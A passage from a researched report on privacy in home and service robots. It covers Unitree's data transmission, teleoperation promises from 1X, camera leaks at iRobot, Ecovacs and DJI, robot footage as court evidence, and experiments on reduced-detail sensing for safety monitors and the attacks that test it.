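Unitree disputes the more alarming reading of the researchers' findings. On 29 September 2025 it announced that it had completed most of the fixes for the security flaws they had found, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Tiger Brokers' investor news page *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* reports that, according to the company, the robot may send its serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the owner's own country once the owner authorises a network connection. Unitree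 also says it collects no private data without authorisation. The researchers had said the servers were in China. The robot's configuration names one server for China and another for everywhere else, which partly fits Unitree's account. But a server's location does not settle which government could compel a Chinese company to hand over the data on it.

*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, notes that the public evidence rests mainly on these two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale. It also warns that orientation and joint data can be sensitive if someone collects them for long enough. A message every five minutes makes 288 a day, which would show fairly clearly when a household or laboratory uses its robot and when nobody is there.

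An owner can stop the messages by disconnecting the robot from the internet. According to the longer report, this is the only complete protection, but it also cuts off remote management and software updates, including corrections to the software that keeps the robot from hurting people.

In a statement carried by TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree confirmed that intruders had misused a third-party remote-access service to control customers' Go1 robot dogs, an older product, and watch their video streams. According to OECD's *US Lawmakers Warn of Backdoor Threat in Chinese Unitree Robots* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news reports, a US congressional committee asked for an investigation because prisons, police forces and the military were using Unitree robot dogs. Prisoners have little say over being recorded because they cannot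 unplug the robot or leave the room.

### What makers promise

1X openly uses remote operators to guide its household humanoid, NEO, through chores it cannot yet do alone, and they see the home through the robot's cameras. The company has promised that an operator will connect only after the owner approves, that software will blur people in the picture, and that the owner can mark parts of the home as off limits.

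These controls would protect the owner better than guests or cleaners, who have no say in the approval. Approval also works better for chores than for emergencies, since an owner lying injured on the floor may be unable to approve anything. Blurring depends on software finding every person in every frame, including a child half hidden behind a sofa. It also protects people much more if the robot blurs the video before sending it, because otherwise the company's servers receive the original and only the operator sees the blurred version. Off-limits zones are easier to trust, provided that the robot stays out of them and does not film them through an open door.

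1X's *Privacy Policy* (27 October 2025) does not mention any of these controls. It covers data from the company's website and its dealings with customers, such as contact details, payments, cookies and job applications. It has no rule on how long 1X keeps footage from NEO's cameras or whether the company may train AI models on it. For the data it does cover, it sets no fixed retention period and refers to criteria such as legal requirements and the company's business interest.

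Other parts of the website policy also fit a robot poorly. 1X writes that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, but a robot in a family home would film them. The policy also allows 1X to transfer personal information if it merges, sells assets or goes bankrupt. Few owners would want that term to apply to video of their bedrooms, even if they may tolerate it for a mailing list. The option to refuse product-improvement use, which TechRadar described, presumably appears in another document. None of the inspections described above covered NEO, so the only evidence for the three controls is the company's own statements.

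Boston Dynamics makes a narrower claim about Stretch, a warehouse robot that unloads boxes from trailers, saying that the performance metrics it collects contain no images. This claim is easier to uphold because counting boxes and faults does not require images and Stretch works around few people. But it covers only the metrics, and leaves open whether support staff can look through the cameras when the robot gets stuck, as NEO's operators would. Even without images, metrics can be used to monitor workers, since a record of every stop and restart indicates how quickly the person on shift responded.

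### Three leaks and their causes

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published images that development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum had taken inside homes. One showed a woman on a toilet. Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026) explain in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that iRobot had sent images from test households to a data-labelling contractor, whose workers mark objects in pictures so that software can learn to recognise them. Some of these workers posted images in private social media groups.

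The people affected were iRobot's employees and paid testers, who had agreed to send the company recordings. iRobot said it would stop working with the contractor responsible. The company collected the footage to train object recognition, and the leak happened because the training process gave staff access to it. Object recognition helps a robot avoid people and pets, so the images did serve safety indirectly. But the training did not require a labeller to see a recognisable person on a toilet. iRobot could have removed such frames before sending them out, although a person or a program would have had to look at them first.

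In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that one Minnesota family heard racist abuse from their robot's speaker while an intruder had access to its camera and steering. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other services and promised a security update for later that year. The number of households affected is unknown. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a separate demonstration from the same year, in which the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that outsiders could turn on the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs robots. The cameras were meant for navigation and for owners to look in on their homes, but weak security gave outsiders access to them.

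The exposure of DJI's Romo vacuum in early 2026 was larger. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to study how it communicated with DJI's servers. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 other robots in 24 countries, including their live cameras, microphones, maps and status data. The robots' internet addresses also indicated roughly where they were. A social media post reproduced in the article put the number at over 10,000 robots. The higher figure may include DJI power stations, some of which had the same flaw.

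Azdoufal took his findings to the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its staff had already found the flaw in late January and that two independent researchers then reported it. The company released fixes on 8 and 10 February, which installed automatically. It said the activity it observed came mainly from researchers testing the system and that it had found no evidence of misuse. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI paid one researcher $30,000 for a single discovery and fixed a separate flaw in the camera's PIN protection by late February.

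A Romo needs its camera to navigate and to tell a kitchen from a bedroom, but neither task requires a microphone or sending live video to a server. Features that let owners watch and listen remotely do require a server connection, and the flaw let strangers see what the owner could see. DJI stored the data in the United States, but as TechSpot notes, Azdoufal reached it from Spain, and a maker's own employees could have similar access. A company's promise about where it keeps footage therefore offers little protection unless it also strictly limits who can open it.

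DJI lists three security certifications for its Romo robot vacuum, including one for ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices. It does not date them, but if they were issued before a customer found the flaw by accident, the tests missed it.

None of these three companies collected the footage to check whether its robot was behaving safely. iRobot wanted training data, and the other two offered navigation and remote viewing. There is little direct evidence of leaks from safety monitoring itself, probably because few home robots have had remote safety staff so far. This lack of evidence isn't reassuring, because a remote operator needs the same kind of live connection that exposed the Romo owners, and an archive of incidents kept for investigators attracts the same curiosity as the Roomba images did. Carmakers' staff have already shared footage from customers' cars.

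The causes need different remedies. Better passwords and access checks would have helped with Ecovacs and DJI but not with iRobot, whose labellers had permission to see the images. Limiting what staff may view would have helped with iRobot but not in the case of the Minnesota family. Capturing or sending less data would have reduced the harm in every case.

### Recordings as evidence

A robot's owner can also use its camera to watch the household. Fradella and colleagues describe a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. In late 2023 he opened the app of their robot vacuum to speak to her and saw her with another man through its live camera. He recorded the video and used it to win about US$16,000 in damages from her and the man.

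The Taoyuan District Court then convicted him for making the recording. On 18 August 2026, it sentenced him to five months in prison and a fine of NT$150,000, about US$5,000 (Alston, 2026, *Man Wins $16,000 Proving Wife's Affair*). It reasoned that proving the affair did not make the recording lawful and that marriage does not remove a spouse's right to privacy.

Fradella and colleagues consider both rulings defensible, and they seem right. A court may decide that a true fact deserves compensation while punishing the way someone obtained it. But together the rulings create a poor incentive, because the damages were larger than the fine and only the prison sentence made the recording not worth making. The robot had worked exactly as its maker intended. None of the security measures that would have protected the Romo owners would have helped the wife, but a light or sound that showed her when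 someone was watching might have.

Police and prosecutors also want household recordings. Fradella and colleagues give the example of James Bates, an Arkansas man accused of murdering a friend who had died in his hot tub. Prosecutors sought recordings from his Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Bates eventually agreed to release them, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017. Privacy International, a campaign group, expects that such data will seldom decide a case alone and will more often support or contradict other evidence or lead investigators to it. A robot would provide more information than a speaker because it moves from room to room and keeps a map of where it has been.

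A recording may still be available after it is deleted. Early in 2026, Google retrieved video from a Nest doorbell camera for an abduction investigation, despite earlier indications that the footage was gone, according to Popular Science. The video helped the search for a missing woman, but its recovery also means that owners who delete a clip cannot assume the company has no copy. The 1X policy lets the company give personal information to law enforcement, government authorities and private parties when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate, which is a looser test than requiring a court order.

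The value of a robot's recording as evidence depends on how reliable the robot is. Suppose a log shows that a robot stopped at 02:10 because it had detected a person, but the only resident says nobody was there. Some of the monitors tested raise alarms in many harmless moments, so the entry would be weak evidence that someone else was in the home. A court would need the monitor's false alarm rate, which the maker may never have measured in a real home. It would also need the video to check the entry, and that video would show the resident's hallway at night.

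Poor security also makes a robot's recordings weaker evidence. Unitree acknowledged in a statement on the Go1 that the intruders could change data and programs on customers' robots, as well as watch the video. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether a recording from such a machine was genuine, or whether its owner was the person driving it. An accident investigator would have the same doubts. Protecting a robot's records from outsiders therefore serves oversight as much as privacy.

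### How often leaks happen

These cases don't show how often robots leak, because researchers, journalists and courts found them by examining particular machines they had a reason to look at. IEEE Spectrum quotes Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, as saying that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Unitree's long list of known flaws is therefore poor evidence that it is worse than its competitors. The longer G1 report rates the robot's security as more elaborate than that of any other commercial robot its researchers had examined.

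The inspection of three consumer robots found serious flaws in all three, but that doesn't show that most models have them. Even if the researchers had picked the models at random, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with serious flaws in as few as 37% of models. They did not pick at random, so the true share may be even lower. A flaw in a model also doesn't mean that a household was harmed. Nearly 7,000 Romo vacuums were open to strangers, but strangers might have watched only a handful of families, or none.

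Silent intrusions are the hardest to count. The Minnesota family learned of theirs because the intruder shouted. If the intruder had only watched, the family would have had no reason to complain, and the company would have had to find the intrusion in its own access records. DJI's finding of no misuse is useful, but DJI was investigating its own flaw, and the finding depends on how much its servers recorded about who opened which camera. Some companies may not have enough information to tell whether anyone misused their data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, cites a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was.

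Trends in these reports are also hard to interpret. The AI agent helped inspect the three consumer robots in about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 for human specialists, and Azdoufal also used an AI assistant. As finding flaws takes less work, reports of them will probably multiply even if robots become safer. The number of robots in homes is also growing, so a useful rate would need to divide reports by the number of robots in use.

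A regulator or consumer group could get better figures by buying a random sample of the models on sale and inspecting them all in the same way, which would show what share sends unencrypted data or lacks a consent notice. Measuring how often staff or strangers watch would require makers to record every time someone opens a live camera or stored clip, and to let an outside auditor compare those records with the reasons given. The records would mostly monitor the people watching, and the auditor would need only the time, account and reason for each viewing, not the footage.

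## Experiments that reduce what the camera captures

Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, made an early attempt to measure how capturing less affects a robot's work. They imagined a remote worker steering a robot around a customer's home. Less detailed video protects the customer's privacy, but an operator who sees too little may fail at the task, break something or hurt someone.

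Butler and colleagues tested four filters. Blur made most printed text illegible, and an edge filter left only outlines. A "superpixel" filter grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gave each group its average colour, which removed fine detail but kept the boundaries of objects. The last filter also changed the colours to hide familiar brands. In the one task they studied, they found that one filter greatly improved privacy with only a small loss in performance, and that strong filtering reduced performance less as operators gained practice.

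They filtered the whole picture because companies call in human operators to handle objects that software cannot recognise, and software cannot black out a bank statement it does not recognise. Another study from that year, *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (2015), instead tested hiding particular objects from the operator by replacing, redacting or blurring them. Newer experiments mostly test how well software works on degraded images.

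### Where the reduction happens

A robot can capture less through its choice of sensor, hide things in software just after capture, or point its camera elsewhere.

| Method | Removes | Leaves | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low resolution | print, faces, small objects | rough colours and layout | Software can draw a sharper picture, but mostly by guessing |
| Depth camera | colour, print, screen contents | 3D shape of rooms and bodies | Not the colours, but body shape may still identify people |
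| Low-resolution thermal camera | colour, print, faces | warm bodies, posture, movement | Mostly not |
| Radar | nearly all appearance | distance, speed, rough movement | Mostly not, but ways of moving can be distinctive |
| Event camera | whatever is still relative to the camera | moving edges, precisely timed | Partly, because software can rebuild video from the edges |
| Blurring lens | fine detail | large shapes and colours | Partly, if someone knows how the lens blurs |
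| Masking software | the faces or objects it detects | everything else | Not if it blacks them out, but the robot held the original first |
| Turning away or staying out | everything in that direction | nothing | No |

When the sensor itself reduces detail, no sharper picture ever exists for an intruder or an employee to find. Participants in one user study, *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), also preferred protection at the sensor. None of these methods alone makes a record anonymous, and *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) warns that the shapes and layout a robot extracts can still reveal what kind of home it is in.

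### Tiny pictures and depth

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, had a robot search for a sofa, chair, table or painting using images of 16 by 16 pixels. Their software draws a sharper picture from the tiny one and then labels each region with a type of object, a task called semantic segmentation. They trained both steps together because the pictures that looked most realistic were not the easiest to label. The robot turned on the spot, taking ten images. If it recognised the target, it drove towards it, and otherwise it followed the floor to a new position and looked again.

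The robot succeeded in 85.0% of 40 trials, compared with 92.5% using images of 384 by 384 pixels. The difference of three trials is too small to tell whether the true drop in success rate is close to zero or much larger.

Training strongly affected how well networks handled tiny images. Huang and colleagues measured how far the predicted regions overlapped the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best network scored 0.42 with full-size images, and their system scored 0.31 with tiny ones. Networks trained on full-size images scored no more than 0.07 on tiny ones. A test that blurs the input of an existing system may therefore mostly measure the effect of not retraining it.

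To test privacy, the researchers used an AI model to check 130 images of faces, bank cards, passports and private chats for readable private information. It flagged 73% of the images at full size, 34% at 32 by 32 pixels and none at 16 by 16. When they asked only whether private information was present, it still flagged 52% of the 16-by-16 images, partly because the outline of a bank card was recognisable.

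The same group later combined a tiny colour image, of 16 by 12 pixels, with a detailed depth image that records how far away each point is. In Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, the overlap scores, here out of 100, were as follows:

| Input | Rooms from the training collection | Rooms from a new collection |
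|---|---|---|
| Full colour and depth | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| Tiny colour and depth | 72.2 | 41.2 |
| Depth only | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| Tiny colour only | 40.6 | 17.7 |

In rooms like those it had trained on, the reduced system did as well as one with full colour. Its one-point lead means little because the full-colour score comes from a different network. In the new collection it trailed by more than nine points, which matters more for a household robot because each customer's home is new to it. Most of the useful information came from depth. The labels become less certain without any colour, as Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026) also note in *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications*.

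Text-reading software recovered 331 of 384 pieces of text from the full-colour images, and none from the depth images or the tiny colour images. In a trial with a real robot, the system located five of six pieces of furniture and doors but also reported two tables that were not there.

Both experiments used an ordinary camera and shrank its images in software, so the robot briefly held the sharp originals. Huang and colleagues leave tests with true low-resolution sensors to future work. Those sensors would add noise that shrinking a clean image does not reproduce.

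### Watching for falls with heat

Fall detection is the best test so far of whether a safety monitor can work with poor images. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) gave short thermal videos to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general AI model from Google, and asked whether anyone had fallen. They work for Senecta, the company developing the monitor. They first used a public collection of falls that six adults had staged in a laboratory, recorded with a thermal sensor of 32 by 24 pixels. They then averaged neighbouring pixels to imitate cheaper sensors. The table shows the share of 140 falls, excluding falls from a bed, that each of two model versions detected.

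| Resolution | Pixels | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 24 | 768 | 69% | 80% |
| 16 × 12 | 192 | 48% | 61% |
| 8 × 6 | 48 | 34% | 51% |

False alarms stayed rare, with none in 182 harmless clips at the two higher resolutions, and two and five at the lowest. Lower resolution mainly made the monitor miss falls. When a person appears as only a few warm blocks near the bottom of the picture, falling looks much like walking out of view.

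The wording of the question had an effect of similar size. Junca and Junca had instructed the model that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Deleting that sentence raised detection at the highest resolution from 69% to 83%. Two conventional detectors they built from the laboratory recordings caught 94% and 100% of the same falls. The 768 pixels therefore held enough information to find nearly every staged fall, but the general model failed to use it.

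Junca and Junca also recorded eight days in an occupied bedroom, using a microphone and a sharper thermal camera of 160 by 120 pixels. The household accident tests lacked this kind of evidence. A simple trigger picked out clips with movement and sound, which the model then reviewed. Over 76 hours of ordinary life, the model raised no false alarms in 395 clips, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2 a day. The conventional detectors, which had done well in the laboratory, raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day.

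But the model caught only four of the nine falls that people staged in front of the camera. Without the sentence about going out of view, it caught all nine, and 13 of another 15 that ended behind furniture or below the picture, but it also flagged two occasions when someone deliberately lay down. Junca and Junca found no false alarms when they checked this version on 73 ordinary clips, but that is too few to rule out about six false alarms a day. Staged falls may also differ from real ones. Performers got up within seconds, and the model more often recognised a fall when the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip.

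Sound made up for part of what the camera missed. Under an earlier set of instructions, the model detected 10 of the 15 hidden falls with sound and five without it. A system that cannot record a face may therefore still record every conversation in the bedroom. Coarse images reduce what each recording shows, but the prototype still recorded the household's bedroom continuously and stored the raw recordings minute by minute on a server. At the rate seen in ordinary life, it would send about 125 clips a day to a model that Google hosts.

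### Radar, event cameras and blurring lenses

Radar measures how far away things are and how fast they move by timing reflected radio waves. It works in the dark and cannot capture written text. Junca and Junca cite earlier trials of radar fall detectors that ran in homes for months, but researchers in such trials report false alarms in different units, so the sensors are hard to compare.

Each pixel of an event camera reports only changes in brightness. A fixed event camera would clearly show a person falling but barely show them once they lay still, so a monitoring system would have to keep a record of the fall. These cameras may also protect privacy less than they seem to. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026) covers a method that rebuilds ordinary video from event data while disguising the faces, which would be unnecessary if the data did not contain them.

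A lens can also blur the scene before light reaches the sensor. Francesco Pittaluga and Sanjeev Koppal designed such optics for miniature sensors in 2015, in work cited by *Balancing Privacy and Action Performance* (2025). Unlike software blur, this blur could not be switched off remotely, either by an intruder who took over the robot or by an operator who urgently needed to read a label.

### Masking people and objects

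Software can also hide parts of a sharp image. In *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026), Singh and Seif of Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested whether a monitor could still spot a construction worker standing under a suspended load when the worker's appearance was hidden. They altered the workers' whole bodies in 55 computer-generated clips, because clothing, build and gait can identify someone whose face is covered.

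| How workers appeared | Workers still detected | Score against human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (baseline) | 0.757 |
| Outlines only | 80.2% | 0.742 |
| Cartoon | 88.9% | 0.767 |
| Pixelated | 63.1% | 0.762 |
| Blurred | 41.4% | 0.671 |

Methods that kept the body's shape worked much better than blur. When the software still detected a worker, it also located them accurately, so the main danger was failing to detect a worker at all.

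The scores in the last column are weaker evidence. They combine the share of dangerous clips caught with the share of alarms that were correct, with more weight on the first. Since 27 of the 55 clips were dangerous, a program that called every clip dangerous would score about 0.83, higher than any version of the monitor. The human labels were not very reliable either, as two people labelling the same clip agreed only modestly more often than chance. Singh and Seif did not measure how well any of the disguises protected identity.

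Other tests suggest that strong masking can make people harder to detect. In *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025), Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev compared ways of disguising people. The methods that scored best for privacy changed the whole image and made people hardest to detect. Replacing each person with an artificial one barely affected detection. This method scored worst on their automatic privacy measure, but they consider it strong protection in practice because the person shown does not exist.

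Some systems pass on derived data instead of images. The detector in *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2026) discards the colour frames after its first processing step and works from depth data, at 5.5 frames per second on a small on-board computer. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (2026) proposes using points on the body instead of video. The software in *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) anonymises the numbers a video model computes internally, and detection of unusual events works about as well as it does on raw video.

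### A guarantee for masking

Masking software does not protect people it fails to detect. In *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify that risk. In their system, the user writes a rule, for example that no face may be visible when a person is in view. A detection model then looks for the objects named in the rule in every frame and outputs a confidence score.

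Such models tend to be overconfident, so Choi and colleagues first run the model on labelled example images and measure its errors. A statistical method called conformal prediction then converts each confidence score into a minimum probability that the detection is right. The software multiplies the probability for the new frame by the probability for all earlier frames. For example, if the earlier frames have at least a 0.8 chance of obeying the rule and the new frame has at least a 0.7 chance, the whole video has at least a 0.56 chance. If the result falls below the user's chosen threshold, the software hides more objects and recalculates before releasing the frame.

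The guarantee therefore weakens as the video gets longer. A guaranteed probability of 0.999 for each frame falls to 0.37 over 1,000 frames, which is 71 seconds at 14 frames per second. Staying above 0.8 for an hour would require about 0.999996 per frame. A robot could restart the calculation for each clip, but the guarantee would cover only that clip. The guarantee also holds only if the example images resemble what the robot will see, and a maker cannot collect examples from every customer's home.

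Choi and colleagues' software caught an average of 0.97 of the sensitive objects in test videos of 10 to 200 frames. This is a measured result, separate from the guarantee. They assembled the videos from unrelated photographs and inserted pictures of people at random. Results depended on the detection model, though all three they tried did better than two general AI models. On real driving images, the share of licence plates and similar objects caught stayed above 0.8. Even a share of 0.97 leaves three objects in a hundred uncovered, and one uncovered frame can be enough to show a face.

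Choi and colleagues also ran the software on a household robot, a small driving robot and a drone. The guarantee was 0.81 for the household run and 0.84 for the driving run. The driving robot had to stop for cars and people, and it behaved the same with and without masking. This is encouraging, but the driving rules mainly hid faces, number plates and road names. The stopping test did not cover the household rule, which hid laptops, medication and whole people. In a separate test, the software began to get worse at finding other objects when a rule named five kinds of object, because the masks covered nearby objects too.

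Masking also takes time. Choi and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds per frame for each kind of object on a graphics processor, so masking three kinds would take about 0.2 seconds. In the earlier factory example, a stopping system that waited for the masked picture would need roughly half a metre more space. It would be safer for the stopping system to use the raw sensor data and for the robot to mask only the video that leaves it.

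### Pixelated navigation and closed rooms

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that how much a robot sees should depend on where it is. Their proposed framework, SPINE, has four levels.

| Level | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, public | park | uses full images and cloud models, and keeps logs |
| L2, internal | office corridor | masks faces and number plates, keeps depth |
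| L3, confidential | private office | processes data on board, narrows its view, detours around private areas, keeps logs only for the session |
| L4, restricted | bedroom, bathroom | cuts off the camera, relies on laser or sparse depth readings, wipes its memory after the task |

If any part of the robot's work meets the conditions for a higher level, the whole robot moves to that level. An instruction that mentions medicine could therefore restrict the cameras as well as the handling of the instruction. Fan and colleagues intend this rule to keep information hidden in one component from reappearing in another, for example in a planning log that shows repeated trips to a medicine cabinet.

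A simulator experiment tested part of this idea with an existing navigation system that followed written directions through buildings. The experiment pixelated the system's colour images with increasing strength, K, where K=1 means no change. Success is the share of trips that reached the destination. Path efficiency also accounts for route length, so a successful trip scores lower if the robot wandered, and a failed trip scores zero.

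| K | Success, familiar buildings | Success, unfamiliar buildings | Path efficiency, familiar | Path efficiency, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.587 | 0.541 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| 32 | 0.392 | 0.340 | 0.258 | 0.237 |

At K=8 in familiar buildings, success fell from 0.66 to 0.46 and path efficiency from 0.60 to 0.34. Efficiency divided by success fell from about 0.91 to 0.74, so even the successful trips became less direct. Fan and colleagues conclude that the written directions keep the robot roughly on course, while the loss of visual landmarks makes it search. The table fits that explanation but does not show what the robot did when it strayed.

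Most of the loss came between K=4 and K=8, and stronger pixelation added little to it. In unfamiliar buildings, K=4 raised success from 0.51 to 0.587. Fan and colleagues do not explain the rise. Mild pixelation may remove details that mislead the system in new places, or the difference may be partly chance. They do not report retraining the system on pixelated images, so a system trained on such images might lose less at higher K.

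The study does not establish how much privacy each value of K provides, because nobody tried to extract private information from the images. It also tested only navigation, and a robot that can find the kitchen with pixelated vision may still fail to notice a child reaching for a pan there.

Fan and colleagues also drove a small wheeled vehicle around a four-by-four-metre test area divided into model rooms. It went from the living room to the kitchen normally, pixelated its images or tilted its camera down before entering the study, and did not enter the bedroom. This means it would not find someone who had fallen beside the bed, although Fan and colleagues give checking on elderly people for falls as an example of the vehicle's work and describe fall detection as an essential function that L4 keeps.

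Keeping the robot out of a room is the only method here that records nothing, but it leaves the room unwatched. As a middle course, a robot can take a less revealing route. In *PANav* (2024), a vision-language model picks a more private path for a robot carrying a sensitive file. Tilting the camera down could work quite well for detecting falls, since a fallen person is on the floor, but the camera would miss a pan on the hob.

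### Does seeing less make a robot less safe?

The argument that capturing less makes robots less safe is that designers who remove detail have to guess what a robot will never need to see, and accidents often involve the unexpected. Fan and colleagues add that heavy restrictions on a robot's planning can disrupt its control and lead to collisions. Their simulated results at K=8 and above support this concern, as do the falls missed at 8 by 6 pixels and the workers missed in blurred images. The nine-point gap in new rooms with tiny colour images is perhaps the most worrying result, because a designer testing only in familiar rooms would not have seen it.

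One argument for capturing less is that each danger depends on a few cues, which a robot can keep while discarding the rest. A robot needs to know distance to stop in time, and it can locate a worker relative to a load without seeing his face. The experiments with cartoon workers and with the driving robot that stopped for people whose faces it had hidden support this. So does the object search with tiny images, though that comparison is based on only 40 trials. Sometimes the less revealing sensor even works better. For example, a thermal camera should detect a pan left on the heat more easily than a colour camera would.

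The reply seems right for dangers that someone has identified and tested, but it is much weaker for dangers that depend on details privacy filters remove. Text is the clearest case. Butler and colleagues designed their filters to obscure text, yet a carer's robot may have to read a label to tell one medicine from another, or bleach from water. The household rule that Choi and colleagues tested hid medication altogether. A robot could open a sharp, narrow view of the label only when it picks up a bottle. This would expose far less than continuous sharp video, provided that the robot can recognise a bottle in its coarse view of the room.

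None of these experiments tested a monitor on the kitchen accidents in HomeSafe-Bench, or similar ones, at reduced resolution. A useful test would retrain a monitor at each of several resolutions, show it the same accidents each time, and count its false alarms in everyday life. Junca and Junca come closest, but they tested only one kind of danger in one bedroom.

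## Experiments on what the reduced data still reveals

Researchers test what reduced data still reveals by acting as attackers. They take only what a robot would store or send, such as a map or a body skeleton, and train software to infer something the reduction should have hidden. This may be a person's identity or activity, the type of room or the objects in it. They then compare the software's success with guessing.

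These experiments give a lower bound on how much the reduced data reveals, because an attacker with better software or more examples might learn more. But the bound holds only under the conditions of the test. Researchers often give their attacker a short list of candidates and clean recordings of everyone on it, and a real attacker may have neither.

### Maps of simulated homes

In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday tested what leaks when a robot keeps its camera images on board and exports only the data that another program, such as a route planner on a company's server, needs for a task. They assumed an attacker who sees the whole export and knows its format. They used 120 simulated household scenes covering four room types: 80 to train the attack software, 20 to choose between versions of it and 20 for the final test.

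The navigation experiment compared three maps, none of which names any object. The metric map shows free floor space at its true position and size. The normalised map keeps the shape of that space but not its absolute position or scale. The topological map keeps only a network of connected points, without distances. A simulated robot completed all 1,000 test trips with each map, and its routes were equally efficient.

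The maps differed in linkability, which is how often someone can match a record to another record of the same place or person. To test this, Xu and Ayday gave an attacker one map of each of the 20 test scenes. They then distorted a map by dropping about 30% of its features and adding noise to its numbers, and the attacker had to pick the scene it came from. They repeated the test with 120 complete simulated houses from a different collection.

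They scored the other attacks by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of real cases the attacker finds with the share of the attacker's claims that are correct. If an attacker finds 8 of 10 bedrooms but labels 16 rooms as bedrooms in total, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5, and the F1 score is 0.62. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

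| Map | Linkability, first collection | Linkability, second collection | Room type (macro-F1) | Presence of private objects (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| Normalised | 0.532 | 0.573 | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Topological | 0.782 | 0.497 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Guessing | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

Dropping position and scale nearly halved linkability without reducing the robot's performance. The topological map contains even less explicit information, yet it was easier to link than the normalised map in the first collection. In the second collection, the normalised map was easier to link, though the margins of error overlap. A designer therefore can't rank maps by how much detail they leave out and has to test each one, preferably in homes like the customers'.

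The attack on the metric map correctly identified whether a room held sensitive belongings in 19 of 20 scenes, based on the shape of the empty floor. An earlier version of the attack, which used only part of the map's information, scored 0.405, no better than guessing. A company that had tested only that version would have concluded that the map was safe. Xu and Ayday checked 33 pairings of an export with an attack and found that in 26 of them the attack did not use some of the information in the export.

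For collision checking, the robot exported each obstacle as an unlabelled box. Rounding the boxes' positions and sizes to one decimal place, or about 10 cm, cut the attacker's score at naming the objects from 0.704 to 0.556, while guessing would score almost zero. It also cut collision-checking accuracy (F1) from 1.000 to 0.950, which is a poor trade for a safety function. The attacker identified the room type perfectly from either set of boxes. The attacker's score on private objects rose from 0.844 to 0.928 with the coarser boxes, but the difference was only one scene in 20. A robot that checks for collisions on board could use the exact boxes without exporting them.

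The clearest success came in fetching tasks, where the export specifies the target for another program. When the robot sent the object's name, the attacker identified it every time. When the robot sent only the region containing the object, the attacker's score fell from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still reached its target in 99.5% of trials. But sending the region hid little else about the home, because the export also included the layout that the planner needed. From that layout, the attacker scored 0.644 on room type and 0.913 on private objects, whether the robot sent a name or a region.

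These results come from simulated scenes, and the linkability test used distorted copies of the same map. Matching would be harder on a real second visit, because someone would have moved the chairs and the attacker might have to search thousands of homes instead of 20. However, the study did not combine exports from several tasks or several weeks, which a company's archive would allow.

### Recognising people without their faces

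Skeleton data are a natural choice for a monitor that looks for falls or unsafe movements. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 40 people that give the 3D positions of 25 joints. Software trained on some of the recordings identified the right person in 75.4% of others filmed from different camera positions, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

They then tried to hide identity by moving the joints, by about 21 cm on average, in a way that should leave the action recognisable. They compared this with an earlier method that alters each frame separately, and with software that transfers the movement onto another person's skeleton. An unaware attacker learns only from unaltered recordings, while an adaptive attacker runs its own recordings through the altering software and learns from the result.

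| Skeleton data | Unaware attacker names the person | Adaptive attacker names the person | Actions recognised by retrained software |
|---|---|---|---|
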